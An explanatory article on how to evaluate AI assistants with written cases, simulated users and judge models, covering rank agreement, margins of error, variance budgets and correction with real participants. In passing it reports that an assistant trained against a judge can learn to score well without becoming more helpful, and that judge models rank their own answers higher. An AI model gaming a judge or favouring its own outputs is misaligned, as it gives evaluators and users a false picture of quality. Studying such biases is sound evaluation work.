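Simulated users can't be expected to predict the outcome of a single conversation well, because even real people often get different results from one another. When two people worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant, they gave different ratings 85% of the time, and in 35% of the pairs only one reached the right answer.

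The 0.37 for documents is based only on the order of the assistants, and people gave seven of the nine nearly the same average, between 8.45 and 8.82, so the order of those seven was mostly noise. An ordinary correlation, which takes account of the size of the differences, was 0.93. The simulated users could identify the two weak assistants but couldn't rank the seven good ones.

A more serious doubt is that GPT-4o wrote each profile from the same conversation that the simulated user was then supposed to predict. If a bad tutor left someone confused and annoyed, the profile could describe a confused, annoyed student, and the new conversation would tend to go badly as well. Some of the improvement from 0.61 to 0.77 may therefore come from information about the outcome leaking into the prompt. Someone testing a new assistant has no such conversations to draw on. Dou and colleagues avoided this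 problem when they later compared 18 assistants using the same set of profiles for all of them, but the 0.7 doesn't come from that comparison.

### Simulated users that learn from people

Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, tested their simulator on questions they had not used to train it. They took 396 multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral judgment from MMLU, a widely used test of language models, and had people answer them with help from GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. On its own, GPT-4o scored 25 points higher than Llama. When people used the models, the gap was 5 to 9 points, depending on whether they had first tried the question by themselves.

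The researchers then trained GPT-4o to play the participants, using the conversations from 60% of the questions. They used the remaining questions to test how well several methods predicted the share of people who would answer correctly.

| Method | Correlation with people, GPT-4o as assistant | Correlation with people, Llama as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant alone, answering with a letter | 0.30 | 0.21 |
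| Assistant alone, answering freely | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user, prompt only | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user, prompt from an earlier study | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Simulated user, trained on people's conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The simulated users that had only a prompt predicted results with real people no better than testing the assistant alone and letting it answer freely, and with Llama they were clearly worse. Chang and colleagues found that an untrained simulated user rarely made the mistakes people make, so it predicted perfect scores on far too many questions. Training largely fixed this. With Llama, however, the simulator trained on thousands of human conversations was only slightly better than testing the assistant alone (0.65 against 0.61).

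Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which the person answered a question wrongly, although GPT-4o got it right every time when given the whole question. In 64% of these conversations, GPT-4o never gave the right answer, often because the person had asked a slightly different question or left something out. A simulated user that learns to write the way people write can reproduce that kind of failure. The medical trial was affected more by a different kind of failure, in which people chose badly among several suggested illnesses.

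### Training against the wrong user

If a simulated user is a good substitute for people, an assistant trained to do well with it should also do well with people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this with two simulated users built from the same language model. One was only prompted to play a user, while the other was also trained on real users' messages from WildChat. They trained a copy of a small assistant against each, then had 283 people work on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and pick the better reply at every turn.

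| Assistant | Score with the prompted user | Score with the learned user | People's preference over the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with the prompted user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with the learned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

The prompted user scored the first assistant 20 points higher after training, but people couldn't tell it from the untrained one. The prompted user also rated the two trained assistants equally. People preferred the one trained with the learned user 57.3% of the time, and the learned user rated that one higher too.

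Another result with the learned user did not hold for real people. In its conversations, the assistant trained with the prompted user led the untrained one by 12 points, but people saw no difference between the two. The judges may be part of the reason. The same models scored these conversations and rewarded the assistants during training, and an assistant can learn to score well with a judge without becoming more helpful, however realistic the simulated user is. The tasks also differed, since the simulated users pursued all sorts of goals and the people only wrote blog posts, stories and personal statements.

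### When prediction is likely to work

Training a simulated user on real conversations from the same kind of task helps more than using a stronger model. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, using a larger model for the prompted user did not clearly improve the assistants trained with it, while using a larger model for the learned user did. But Chang and colleagues tested their trained simulator only on new questions, with the same two assistants and the same kind of participant. It is unknown whether the simulator would predict results for an assistant it was not trained on, which is usually what a tester needs. General chat logs may not be enough for a task with precise facts, since simulators trained on them muddled their τ-bench instructions.

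Predictions are also more reliable for averages over many conversations than for a single scenario, and for large differences between assistants than for small ones. They are more reliable for people who resemble those the simulator was checked against. The error was 12 points for one group of Americans and 20 for another, so a single overall figure would not have shown which people the assistant served worst.

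The outcome being predicted matters just as much. A simulated patient may reasonably predict whether an assistant will ask the woman with the headache how her pain began, since that depends mostly on the assistant. If the assistant then tells her that it could be a migraine or a bleed around the brain, what happens next depends on her, and a language model playing her will nearly always choose the bleed as the explanation.

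## Do the two methods rank assistants in the same order?

Someone choosing between assistants can tolerate scores that are too high, as long as the best assistant still ranks first. Written cases and simulated users usually give the same order when the assistants differ widely. When scores are close, the two methods often give different orders, but so can two runs of the same test.

### Working out a rank correlation

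The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. The tester ranks the assistants under each method and takes d, the difference between an assistant's two ranks. For n assistants,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

The four models in *Evaluating Large Language Model Diagnostic Performance on JAMA Clinical Challenges* make a small example, with ranks in brackets.

| Model | Written case, options | Conversation, options | Conversation, no options |
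|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 79.8% (1) | 69.1% (1) | 31.7% (1) |
| GPT-4o | 74.5% (2) | 51.3% (2) | 20.7% (3) |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 70.9% (3) | 49.7% (3) | 22.9% (2) |
| LLaMA retrained on DeepSeek-R1 | 69.0% (4) | 34.0% (4) | 9.3% (4) |

Between the first two columns, every rank difference d is 0, so ρ is 1. The four models in CRAFT-MD also kept their order. Between the first and last columns, GPT-4o and LLaMA-3 swap places, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. The order changed only when the answer options were removed too, so conversation alone didn't cause the swap.

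Comparing only four models provides little evidence about whether the two methods agree. Four models can be ranked in 24 different orders, so two unrelated tests would agree perfectly one time in 24 and have a Spearman correlation of at least 0.8 one time in six.

When models tie, each gets the average of the ranks they jointly occupy, and ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of ranks. Most of the values below were calculated this way from published scores.

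### Larger comparisons, mostly in coding

Laban and Hayashi gave 15 models the same instructions both whole and in pieces, which makes theirs one of the largest matched rankings. Across the 13 models with scores on all six tasks, ρ between the two sets of average scores is about 0.95.

The average doesn't show how much ρ differs between tasks. On Python code, scores with full instructions ranged from 19% to 99%, and ρ was 0.95. When the task was issuing commands to other programs, nine of the 15 models scored between 94% and 99% with full instructions, and ρ was only 0.54. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked third on that task with full instructions (97.8%) but twelfth in conversation (36.3%).

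Chance can't explain all of the difference between the two rankings. The full instructions were too easy to separate the nine models, so their order on that test is nearly arbitrary. In conversation, the same nine scored between 33% and 72% on roughly 100 instructions, each run ten times.

*When Benchmarks Talk* (Pan, Shar and colleagues, 2025) shortened programming problems to one-sentence summaries and had a simulated user, who knew the full problem and a correct solution, give feedback on up to five attempts. On the 70 problems from the LiveCodeBench collection, the ranking of ten models stayed close to the original when the user commented in one sentence (ρ = 0.96) and changed more when the user rewrote the question (ρ = 0.79).

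Pan and colleagues describe many of their correlations as relatively weak, which seems too harsh. Their measure adds up how many places the models move between the two rankings and divides by the maximum possible. It is 0 for identical orders and about 0.73 for unrelated ones. When the user suggested specific changes to the code, the measure ranged from 0.22 to 0.35 across three collections.

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) is a harder coding test. It gave five models 75 tasks, either with full instructions or through a simulated developer who started vaguely and added requirements. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 took the top two places both ways, although their scores fell from about 50% with full instructions to about 25% with the simulated developer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from fifth to third because it lost only 2.5 points, while the two models it overtook lost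 11 to 12. One of those models, Kimi K2.6, usually submitted its work after the developer's first correction, before receiving the remaining requirements. The rank correlation (ρ) between the two methods is 0.7.

*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) tested how models respond to risky requests from teenagers, and reports a correlation (ρ) of 0.73 between results on single messages and results in conversations. GLM-4-32B rose from sixth to first, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth. The single messages are grouped by type of risk and the conversations by how they develop, so the two parts may not test the same cases.

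### How far apart do scores have to be?

Suppose two assistants answer the same n cases, and exactly one of them is right on a share q of those cases. If their scores are close, the margin of error on the difference between them is roughly

2 × √(q / n)

If q is 20%, an observed gap of 10 points exceeds its margin with about 80 cases, a gap of 5 points with about 320, and a gap of 2 points with about 2,000. These figures account only for chance in which cases are included in the test. Tests that use conversations usually need more cases, because the same assistant can pass a case on one run and fail it on another.

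In a triage replication with 60 cases, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first of six models on the original prompt, with 85.8%, but fifth when the models answered patient-style messages in free text, with 76.7%. The rank correlation between the two orders is −0.79, but this is weak evidence of a reversal because four of the six models tied at 80.8% on the original prompt and Opus led the second model by only two or three cases. Even if two models differed in correctness on only 15% of cases, the margin of error for the difference between their scores would be 10 points, which is more than the gap between the best and worst models in either format. This test also involved no conversations, so it doesn't show how the models would rank with simulated users.

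The medical trial with real people has a similar problem. Command R+ named a relevant condition least often when it worked alone (90.8%), but Bean and colleagues found that relevant conditions came up most often in people's conversations with it (73.2%, against 65.7% for GPT-4o). The margins of error for the two conversation figures are 5.7 and 6.2 points, which combine to √(5.7² + 6.2²) = 8.4 points, more than the 7.5-point gap. The ranking in conversation is therefore uncertain, although Command R+ fairly clearly ranks last when working alone.

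Some reversals are too large to dismiss as chance. On the 1,000 NEJM consultations described earlier, GPT-6 Luna scored 4.2 points higher than GLM 5.3 Flash on written cases and 7.0 points lower in conversation. If q is about 25%, the margin is 3.2 points, and both differences exceed it. GPT-4o and HuatuoGPT also reverse order on MedRoundsQA's 1,387 cases, again by more than the margin in both formats.

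Rankings can also change with the interface, even when the questions and the user stay the same. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compares results for the same systems when tested through the developers' programming interface and through their chat products. ρ ranged from 0.07 to 0.96 across benchmarks and averaged 0.52. A tester who runs written cases through one interface and conversations through the other could easily mistake the effect of the interface for a difference between the methods.

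### KlinikeBench and its interchangeable patients

The most detailed check on whether an AI patient affects the ranking comes from KlinikeBench, which Fang and colleagues released in September 2026. About 35 clinicians from Canada and China wrote its 333 tasks, each with a hidden scoring key. The assistant gets a short briefing and has 32 turns, counting both messages and commands to the simulated clinic, to question the patient, order tests and record a diagnosis. To pass a task, it must meet four conditions:

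- The diagnosis matches the correct one or an accepted alternative.
- The assistant has used every required clinic tool, typically five.
- The details of its orders satisfy the task's rules. An imaging order, for example, includes the type of scan and the part of the body.
- It has explicitly asked about every must-ask topic, typically four.

Information that the patient volunteers doesn't count towards the last condition. An assistant can therefore fail for not asking about something the patient has already mentioned, and a talkative AI patient makes this more likely.

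Claude Opus 5 ranked first of 31 models. It got 90.7% of the diagnoses right but passed only 29.4% of the tasks. Across all 31 models, the rank correlation (ρ) between diagnoses and passes is about 0.66. GPT-5.3-codex ranked ninth by diagnosis but 27th by passes, while Kimi-K2.6 ranked 19th by diagnosis but tied for fifth by passes. Changing what is scored can therefore alter a ranking more than switching from written cases to conversation did in most of the coding tests.

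Fang and colleagues also report diagnoses from a written summary for five models, and the models' ranking on the summaries correlates with their ranking in conversation at ρ = 0.6. GPT-4o-mini trailed DeepSeek-v4-pro by 15 points on the summaries but led it by 22 in conversation. With 333 cases, this reversal is much too large to be chance, though the DeepSeek model may have struggled with the simulated clinic more than with the patient.

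Fang and colleagues then replaced the model that played the patient with each of ten others and retested eight assistants on 50 of the tasks. The table shows the share of tasks passed with the original patient and two of the replacements, then the average over all 11 patients.

| Assistant | Original patient (GPT-5.4-mini) | Claude Haiku 4.5 as patient | GPT-5.4 as patient | Average, 11 patients |
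|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 24% | 34% | 38% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26% | 34% | 26% | 31% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30% | 28% | 26% | 30% |
| Grok 4.7 | 20% | 26% | 30% | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18% | 24% | 28% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 16% | 24% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 18% | 16% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 8% | 16% | 18% | 13% |
| ρ with original order | – | 0.88 | 0.36 | – |

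The other eight replacements gave values of ρ between those two. Fang and colleagues conclude that changing the patient "broadly preserves rankings". This is true for Claude Haiku 4.5 but not for GPT-5.4.

Replacing the judge mattered less. Fang and colleagues had three other models decide which must-ask topics the assistant had covered, while the conversations and the other three conditions stayed fixed. With these judges, ρ was between 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.99 when the original judge marked the same conversations again. Under every judge except Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-6 Astra finished first or tied for first. Gemini 3.5 Flash put Claude Opus 5.5 first.

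Each new patient required new conversations, so chance may account for some of the reshuffling. With 50 tasks and q at 20%, the margin on a difference between two assistants is about 13 points. The paper gives two sets of results for what appears to be the same default test on 50 tasks. Claude Opus 5 passed 34% of tasks in one and 24% in the other, and Claude Sonnet 5 passed 20% and 8%. Rerunning the test with the original patient might have changed the order nearly as much as replacing the patient did.

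The averages are more informative than any single column. The top four assistants averaged within a point of one another, and the bottom three averaged well below them. For all 11 patients, each of the top four did at least as well as each of the bottom three. The test can reliably separate the two groups, but it can't show which of the top four is best.

### Judges that favour their own models

A judge model may also be one of the models competing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

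bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote it

A positive value means that the model ranked its own answer higher than the others did. Because they all ranked the same answer, a model isn't counted as biased just for writing good answers.

All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most biased, at 2.94 places. It ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. A test with Sol as its only judge could make Sol look like one of the best models, even though the other judges ranked it near the middle. In a panel of eight judges with equal votes, the same bias would raise Sol's average rank by only about 0.4 places.

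Hiding the models' names didn't reduce the bias. On 200 of the questions, it averaged 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown. The judges may be responding to a familiar style.

The bias was smaller in conversations, between 0.53 and 0.62 places. But the two parts of the study use different cases, so this doesn't show that conversation makes judges fairer. The conversations come from 200 scenarios written for standardized patients, with a separate model playing the patient, and the judges rated the assistant's conduct instead of a single answer.

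The order can also depend heavily on when a test stops. Ansari and colleagues had judges rank the same conversations after two, four, six and eight messages. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked first after two messages and last after eight. Judges also preferred longer replies. At eight messages, doubling the length was associated with ranking 2.7 places higher, though the longer replies may have contained more useful detail or just more words. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so it is not yet known which of these rankings they would agree with.

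### A better assistant can score lower

Even with unlimited cases and perfect judges, the two methods can rank assistants in opposite orders if users change what they ask for. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two assistants that write emails. Both succeed on 90% of routine emails. On difficult ones, assistant A succeeds 30% of the time and assistant B 70%, so B is at least as good on both kinds.

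B also writes more impressive emails, which encourages users to try something difficult next. With either assistant, 10 of 100 users who each start with a routine email give up after a bad draft. The remaining 90 send A 80 routine and 10 difficult requests, or send B 10 routine and 80 difficult ones. A succeeds on 83.3% of these second requests and B on 72.2%.

Li splits the difference into two parts, which here work out as follows:

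- On the requests that A received, B would have scored 87.8%, or 4.4 points more than A.
- B received harder requests than A did, which cost it 15.6 points.

Together, the two parts put B 11.1 points behind. A fixed set of prompts measures only the first part, while a live trial measures both. Li proves that the two tests must rank the assistants in the same order if the first part is larger than the largest possible effect of the change in requests.

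A simulated user with a fixed case mostly avoids this problem, because every assistant has to solve the same case. The problem can return when simulated users reveal information gradually. If a simulated patient tells only a tactful assistant about a difficult fear, that assistant has more ways to fail than one that never heard about it.

### Which order is closer to people's?

When the two methods disagree, only results with real people can show which order to believe. Kim and colleagues ranked five coding models using replays of 58 recorded sessions, then compared that ranking with a public one based on real users' sessions. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the number of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Agreement with the public ranking was 0.80 for their replays, 0.60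 for another benchmark with simulated users, and 0.53 for a benchmark with no user. Five models make only ten pairs, so the difference between 0.80 and 0.60 is the order of one pair.

The results also suggest that there may be no single correct order. On the 26 tasks where the user gave details at the start, GPT-6 Sol came first and Claude Opus 5.5 third. On the 32 tasks with brief openings, Opus came first and Sol third, and the two orders correlated only weakly (ρ = 0.2). The two groups contained different tasks and few cases each, but someone who writes long, careful requests could reasonably want a different model from someone who doesn't.

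*Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) compares several automatic scores with human ratings of systems that recommend products in conversation. Checking recommendations against a fixed answer barely matched the human order (rank correlation ρ of 0.06 to 0.08). Scoring with a simulated user did better, at 0.18 or 0.52 depending on the version. Measuring how varied a system's wording was reached 0.77, although varied wording doesn't make a recommendation good. A high rank correlation can therefore come from an incidental difference between the systems tested.

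### When to trust a ranking

A ranking is worth acting on when the gaps between assistants exceed their margins of error. For a gap of five points, that takes hundreds of cases. The order should also stay the same when the tester changes the AI patient and when the tester changes the judge, preferably to one from a company whose models aren't being compared. Before attributing a new order to a new patient, the tester should rerun the original patient to see how much the order varies between runs. If two assistants keep switching places, the tester should report a tie and choose between them on cost or speed.

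## How can the two methods be combined in one evaluation?

A tester can give an assistant the same cases in several forms, changing one thing at a time, and see where the score drops. Suppose a company is testing a health assistant that tells people how urgently to seek care. It has 400 cases with agreed answers, one of them the woman with the sudden headache, and it runs each case in four forms:

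- a full description in clinical wording, like the written case in the first section
- a full description in the user's words ("It hit me all at once when I picked up a suitcase, and now my neck's stiff"), with no fact added or left out
- a cooperative simulated user, who opens with "My head really hurts, what should I do?" and answers every question fully and accurately
- a difficult simulated user, who opens the same way but mentions the sudden onset only if asked how the pain began, and calls her anticoagulant a blood-pressure tablet

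All four forms end with the assistant giving its advice in its own words, then picking one of four levels of urgency. The same judges score every form, and they see only the final advice and the case file, so the length of a conversation can't sway them. For a shop assistant, checking the final state of the database can replace the judges.

Someone has to check the rewritten descriptions, because an error in a careless rewrite can look like a fault in the assistant. Of the eight rewrites that Fraile Navarro and colleagues replaced, four had softened the signs of urgency and two had made the timing of symptoms relative to test results less clear.

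The difficult user should differ from the cooperative one in what she says about the facts, not in her mood. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) gives the example of a frustrated customer booking a flight. In real conversations, the customer may be frustrated because an earlier assistant was unhelpful. A simulated user told to be frustrated from the start is frustrated with an assistant that has done nothing to cause it.

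### Finding the fault

Unlike the four forms, a fifth run can show whether an assistant failed in conversation because it never obtained a fact or because it didn't use one it had. As in CRAFT-MD, a model rewrites the information revealed in the cooperative conversation as a single message, and the assistant answers that message. The table shows invented results for four assistants.

| What the assistant receives | A | B | C | D |
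|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full description, clinical wording | 72% | 91% | 90% | 91% |
| Full description, user's words | 71% | 73% | 89% | 90% |
| Facts from the cooperative conversation, in one message | 70% | 72% | 71% | 88% |
| Cooperative simulated user | 69% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Difficult simulated user | 63% | 64% | 48% | 61% |

All four score about 70% with the cooperative user, but each needs a different fix. Assistant A lacks medical knowledge, since it gets 28% of cases wrong even with a complete clinical description. Assistant B has the medical knowledge but loses 18 points when the user describes the case in everyday words. Assistant C asks too few questions, so its score falls when it has only the facts it obtained. It also does worst with the difficult user, with whom missed questions do more harm. Assistant D obtains the facts and can use them when they come in one message,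 but not when they are spread over a conversation.

Real assistants usually have a mixture of these faults. The differences are also estimates. If two forms give different results on a quarter of the 400 cases, the margin of error on the difference is 5 points. The 18-point drops are clear, but the drops of one to three points could be due to chance.

The simulated user can also cause a drop in score that looks like the result of poor questioning. Dermatologists who read 180 conversations for Johri and colleagues found that the AI patient's answers were relevant and complete 94% of the time. The incomplete answers typically came when the assistant had asked several questions at once. A tester should read some of the failed conversations before concluding that the assistant did not ask for the information it needed.

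### Why repeats can't replace cases

A score varies for two reasons: some cases are harder than others, and the same case can go well on one run and badly on the next. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, use a standard formula for the two together. With N cases and R runs of each,

variance of the score = (V_case + V_run / R) / N

V_case measures how much the chance of success differs between cases. V_run is the average of p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of success on a case. The product is 0 for a case the assistant always passes or always fails, and 0.25 for one it passes half the time. The margin of error is about twice the square root of the variance.

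Suppose the assistant scores 70% in conversation, with V_case at 0.12 and V_run at 0.09. The company can afford 1,000 conversations.

| Cases | Runs of each | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 7.2 points |
| 200 | 5 | 5.3 points |
| 500 | 2 | 3.6 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.9 points |

Repeating the same 100 cases indefinitely would remove the variance between runs (V_run) but leave the variance between cases, 0.12/100, which gives a margin of 6.9 points. Running 200 cases once each gives a margin of 6.5 points. Repeats measure the assistant's performance on the tested cases more precisely, but they can't show how it would do on other cases. An OSCE needs more stations for the same reason.

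Zhou, Wen and colleagues measured both kinds of variation for 16 models on 99 programming problems. About 80% of the time, a model passed a problem on all five runs or failed it on all five. For the median model, unlimited repeats would have narrowed the margin by only 14%. Conversations probably vary more from run to run, because each of the two models responds to changes in what the other says. In the invented example, unlimited repeats narrow the margin by 24%.

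Repeats are still worthwhile when new cases are expensive. If a case costs c_case to write and check, and a conversation costs c_run to hold and score, the best number of runs is

R = √((V_run / V_case) × (c_case / c_run))

At $40 a case and $2 a conversation, this gives √(0.75 × 20), or about four runs per case. A budget of $10,000 buys 208 cases run four times each, with a margin of 5.2 points. The margin would be 5.9 points with one run per case and 6.3 with 20, so the exact number of runs matters little. Zhou, Wen and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs of each case to estimate the two variances.

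If the company only wants to know whether an update made the assistant worse on its own fixed set of cases, the differences between cases no longer count as error, and repeats are as useful as the formula's V_run term suggests. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to divide a budget between tasks and repeats, using disagreement between runs to bound the error. On a coding benchmark, its margins of error were narrower on average than those from random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, typically by about 30%.

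### More than one simulator and judge

Adding cases doesn't reduce the error that comes from using one particular simulator or judge. A fuller formula, which leaves out interactions between the parts, is

variance = V_case / N + V_run / (N × R) + V_sim / S + V_judge / J

S is the number of simulators and J is the number of judges. Suppose average scores typically vary by 4 points between simulators and 3 points between judges. With one simulator and one judge, the margin for 1,000 cases is 10.4 points rather than 2.9. If the company instead divides 400 cases among four simulators and has three judges score every conversation, the margin is 7.0 points, with fewer than half as many conversations.

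In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found a large effect of this kind in a safety test with 141 items. Differences between judges accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, while prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and eight repeats cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

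People should check the judge models' ratings too, but they need to be asked a precise question. In a deliberately difficult sample from Fraile Navarro and colleagues, a doctor's rating matched both judge models on only 4 of 23 answers. The researchers then asked the doctor again about 15 disputed answers, with separate questions about what the assistant had recommended and what the doctor would have recommended. The doctor agreed with at least one judge about what the assistant had recommended in all 15. Most of the earlier disagreement had been with the benchmark's answer key.

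### Where the time goes

Johri and colleagues estimated that CRAFT-MD's 10,000 conversations would take two to three days of machine time and up to 16 hours of expert time, compared with 1,150 hours if people did all the acting and assessing.

The experts read only 180 conversations, a third of them twice. At four minutes each, these 240 readings take 16 hours. The reading would take the same time if there were 100,000 conversations, as long as a sample of 180 was still large enough to find the simulator's faults.

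The estimate doesn't include writing the cases, most of which came from existing exam questions. If a doctor needed an hour to write and check each one, CRAFT-MD's 2,000 cases would take 2,000 hours, more than all the acting and assessing. A company that needs private cases, to be sure no model was trained on them, can therefore expect to spend most of its budget on writing and checking them.

### Correcting the result with real people

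Averaging the results of several simulators won't remove a fault they all share, such as being too cooperative, but a trial with people can. The company could pick 100 of its 400 cases at random and have a different person play the user in each one, with the same assistant and scoring. One person per case is better than four people on each of 25 cases, for the reason given above.

Suppose people succeed on 55% of the 100 cases. The cooperative simulated user succeeds on 73% of the same cases and on 69% of the other 300. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method for combining a few real measurements with many machine predictions, gives a corrected score:

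corrected score = H + λ × (S_other − S_same)

H is the people's score, S_same is the simulated score on the same cases, and S_other is the simulated score on the rest. With λ at 1, the result is 55 + (69 − 73), or 51%. The correction lowers the people's score because the simulated results suggest that the 100 cases were slightly easier than the others. The simulator's general leniency cancels out because it affects both simulated scores.

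The weight λ comes from Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, who introduced it because a full correction with poor predictions can be less precise than using the people's results alone. For a simple average, the best weight is

λ = r × (s_H / s_S) / (1 + n / N)

Here r is the correlation across cases between the results from people and from simulated users, s_H and s_S are the standard deviations of those two sets of results, n is the number of cases with people (100), and N is the number without people (300). The table shows the margin of error in points.

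| Correlation r | People alone | Full correction (λ = 1) | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 14.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.5 | 9.6 |
| 0.6 | 9.9 | 10.1 | 8.5 |

A correlation of 0.3 is realistic, given how poorly simulated users have predicted the results of single conversations with people. The best weight is then about 0.24 and the corrected score 54%, but the 300 extra simulated conversations narrow the margin by only 0.3 points. A margin of 5 points would take about 400 people. That may be affordable, since Bean and colleagues paid their much larger group only about £2,900. Current simulators are therefore more useful for finding faults before the trial and checking for new ones after each update than for reducing the number of participants.

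For the correction to hold, the company must choose the 100 cases at random rather than pick easy or interesting ones. It must use the same version of the assistant with the same settings throughout, and the participants must resemble the assistant's future users. The result is an average, so it can be right overall but wrong for older people or for emergencies. The company also can't apply one assistant's correction to another, because tests with simulated users may overstate the two assistants' performance by different amounts.

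The same method can correct a judge model, with human ratings of a random sample replacing the trial. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows that significance tests on uncorrected judge scores find too many false differences. For many measures of agreement, the risk is highest when the judge agrees almost perfectly with people, probably because such a judge has little random error to hide a small, consistent bias. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo considers a judge worth using if its squared correlation with human ratings is at least 0.4, and too poor if it is below 0.2. Arawjo's software reports no statistics when there are fewer than 15 human ratings. A simulated user with a correlation of 0.3 would be too poor by the same rule, because its squared correlation is 0.09.

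### Which claims need which evidence

Written cases are enough to test what the assistant knows, or whether one irrelevant detail changes its advice. They may also be enough if the assistant will be given complete information in use, for example when a doctor pastes in a full record. They also serve as a low-effort first filter, because an assistant that fails when given every fact is unlikely to do well in conversation.

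The company needs simulated users to test whether the assistant asks the right questions, and it needs people to test whether its advice is understood. Neither written cases nor simulated users can show how often the assistant misses emergencies in ordinary use, whether patients follow its advice, or whether their health improves. The trial with 100 people wouldn't show these things either, because its participants aren't ill, so the company would need to follow real users.

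The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suggested a similar division in an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA's announcement describes a possible approach, loosely inspired by how doctors are trained and assessed, that starts with benchmarks and then adds "clinical confirmation". According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the confirmation could use standardized patients, past inputs from real patients, doctors' review of real cases, a prospective study, or shadow deployment, in which a system typically runs on live cases without affecting care. Not every device would need a prospective trial. Developers would set the scoring rules and the passing standard in advance.

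Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the agency is considering whether products for patients carry more risk than those for professionals, since patients may be less able to judge an answer. The FDA also asks about systems that become more directive as a conversation goes on, a change that a single-message test can't detect. The FDA's paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and the agency took comments on it until October 19, 2026.

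### What to disclose about the simulator

The most relevant reporting standard is CHART, a checklist for studies of chatbots that give health advice. *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists its 12 items, including the exact model, how the researchers developed their prompts, when and where they ran them, the standard for a correct answer, and the sample size. CHART doesn't cover randomised trials, and none of its items is specifically about simulated users.

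Basic details are often missing. In a review of 137 studies, *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* found that 39% gave the date of their queries, 68% shared their full prompts and 47% shared the chatbot's full answers. A study with a simulated user has a second model to describe, so its report should also include:

- the simulator's model, version and settings, and the date of the runs
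- its full prompt, including any persona, and whether it could see the diagnosis
- the disclosure rule for each case
- what the user says when the case file doesn't answer a question
- when conversations end, and how many the researchers discarded or reran, with reasons
- how often the simulator broke its instructions in a sample that people read, and whether the errors helped or hurt the assistant
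- results for each simulator and judge separately, as well as the average
- any comparison with real people, including who they were, which assistant they used and when

The date of that comparison matters because, as *AutoSim* (2026) points out, a simulator with fixed prompts and rules becomes less like real users as the systems under test change. For example, people may learn to type less as assistants get better at asking questions.

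Bean and colleagues published the full prompt for their simulated patient and named the model they used, so anyone can check what the patient was and wasn't told to do.
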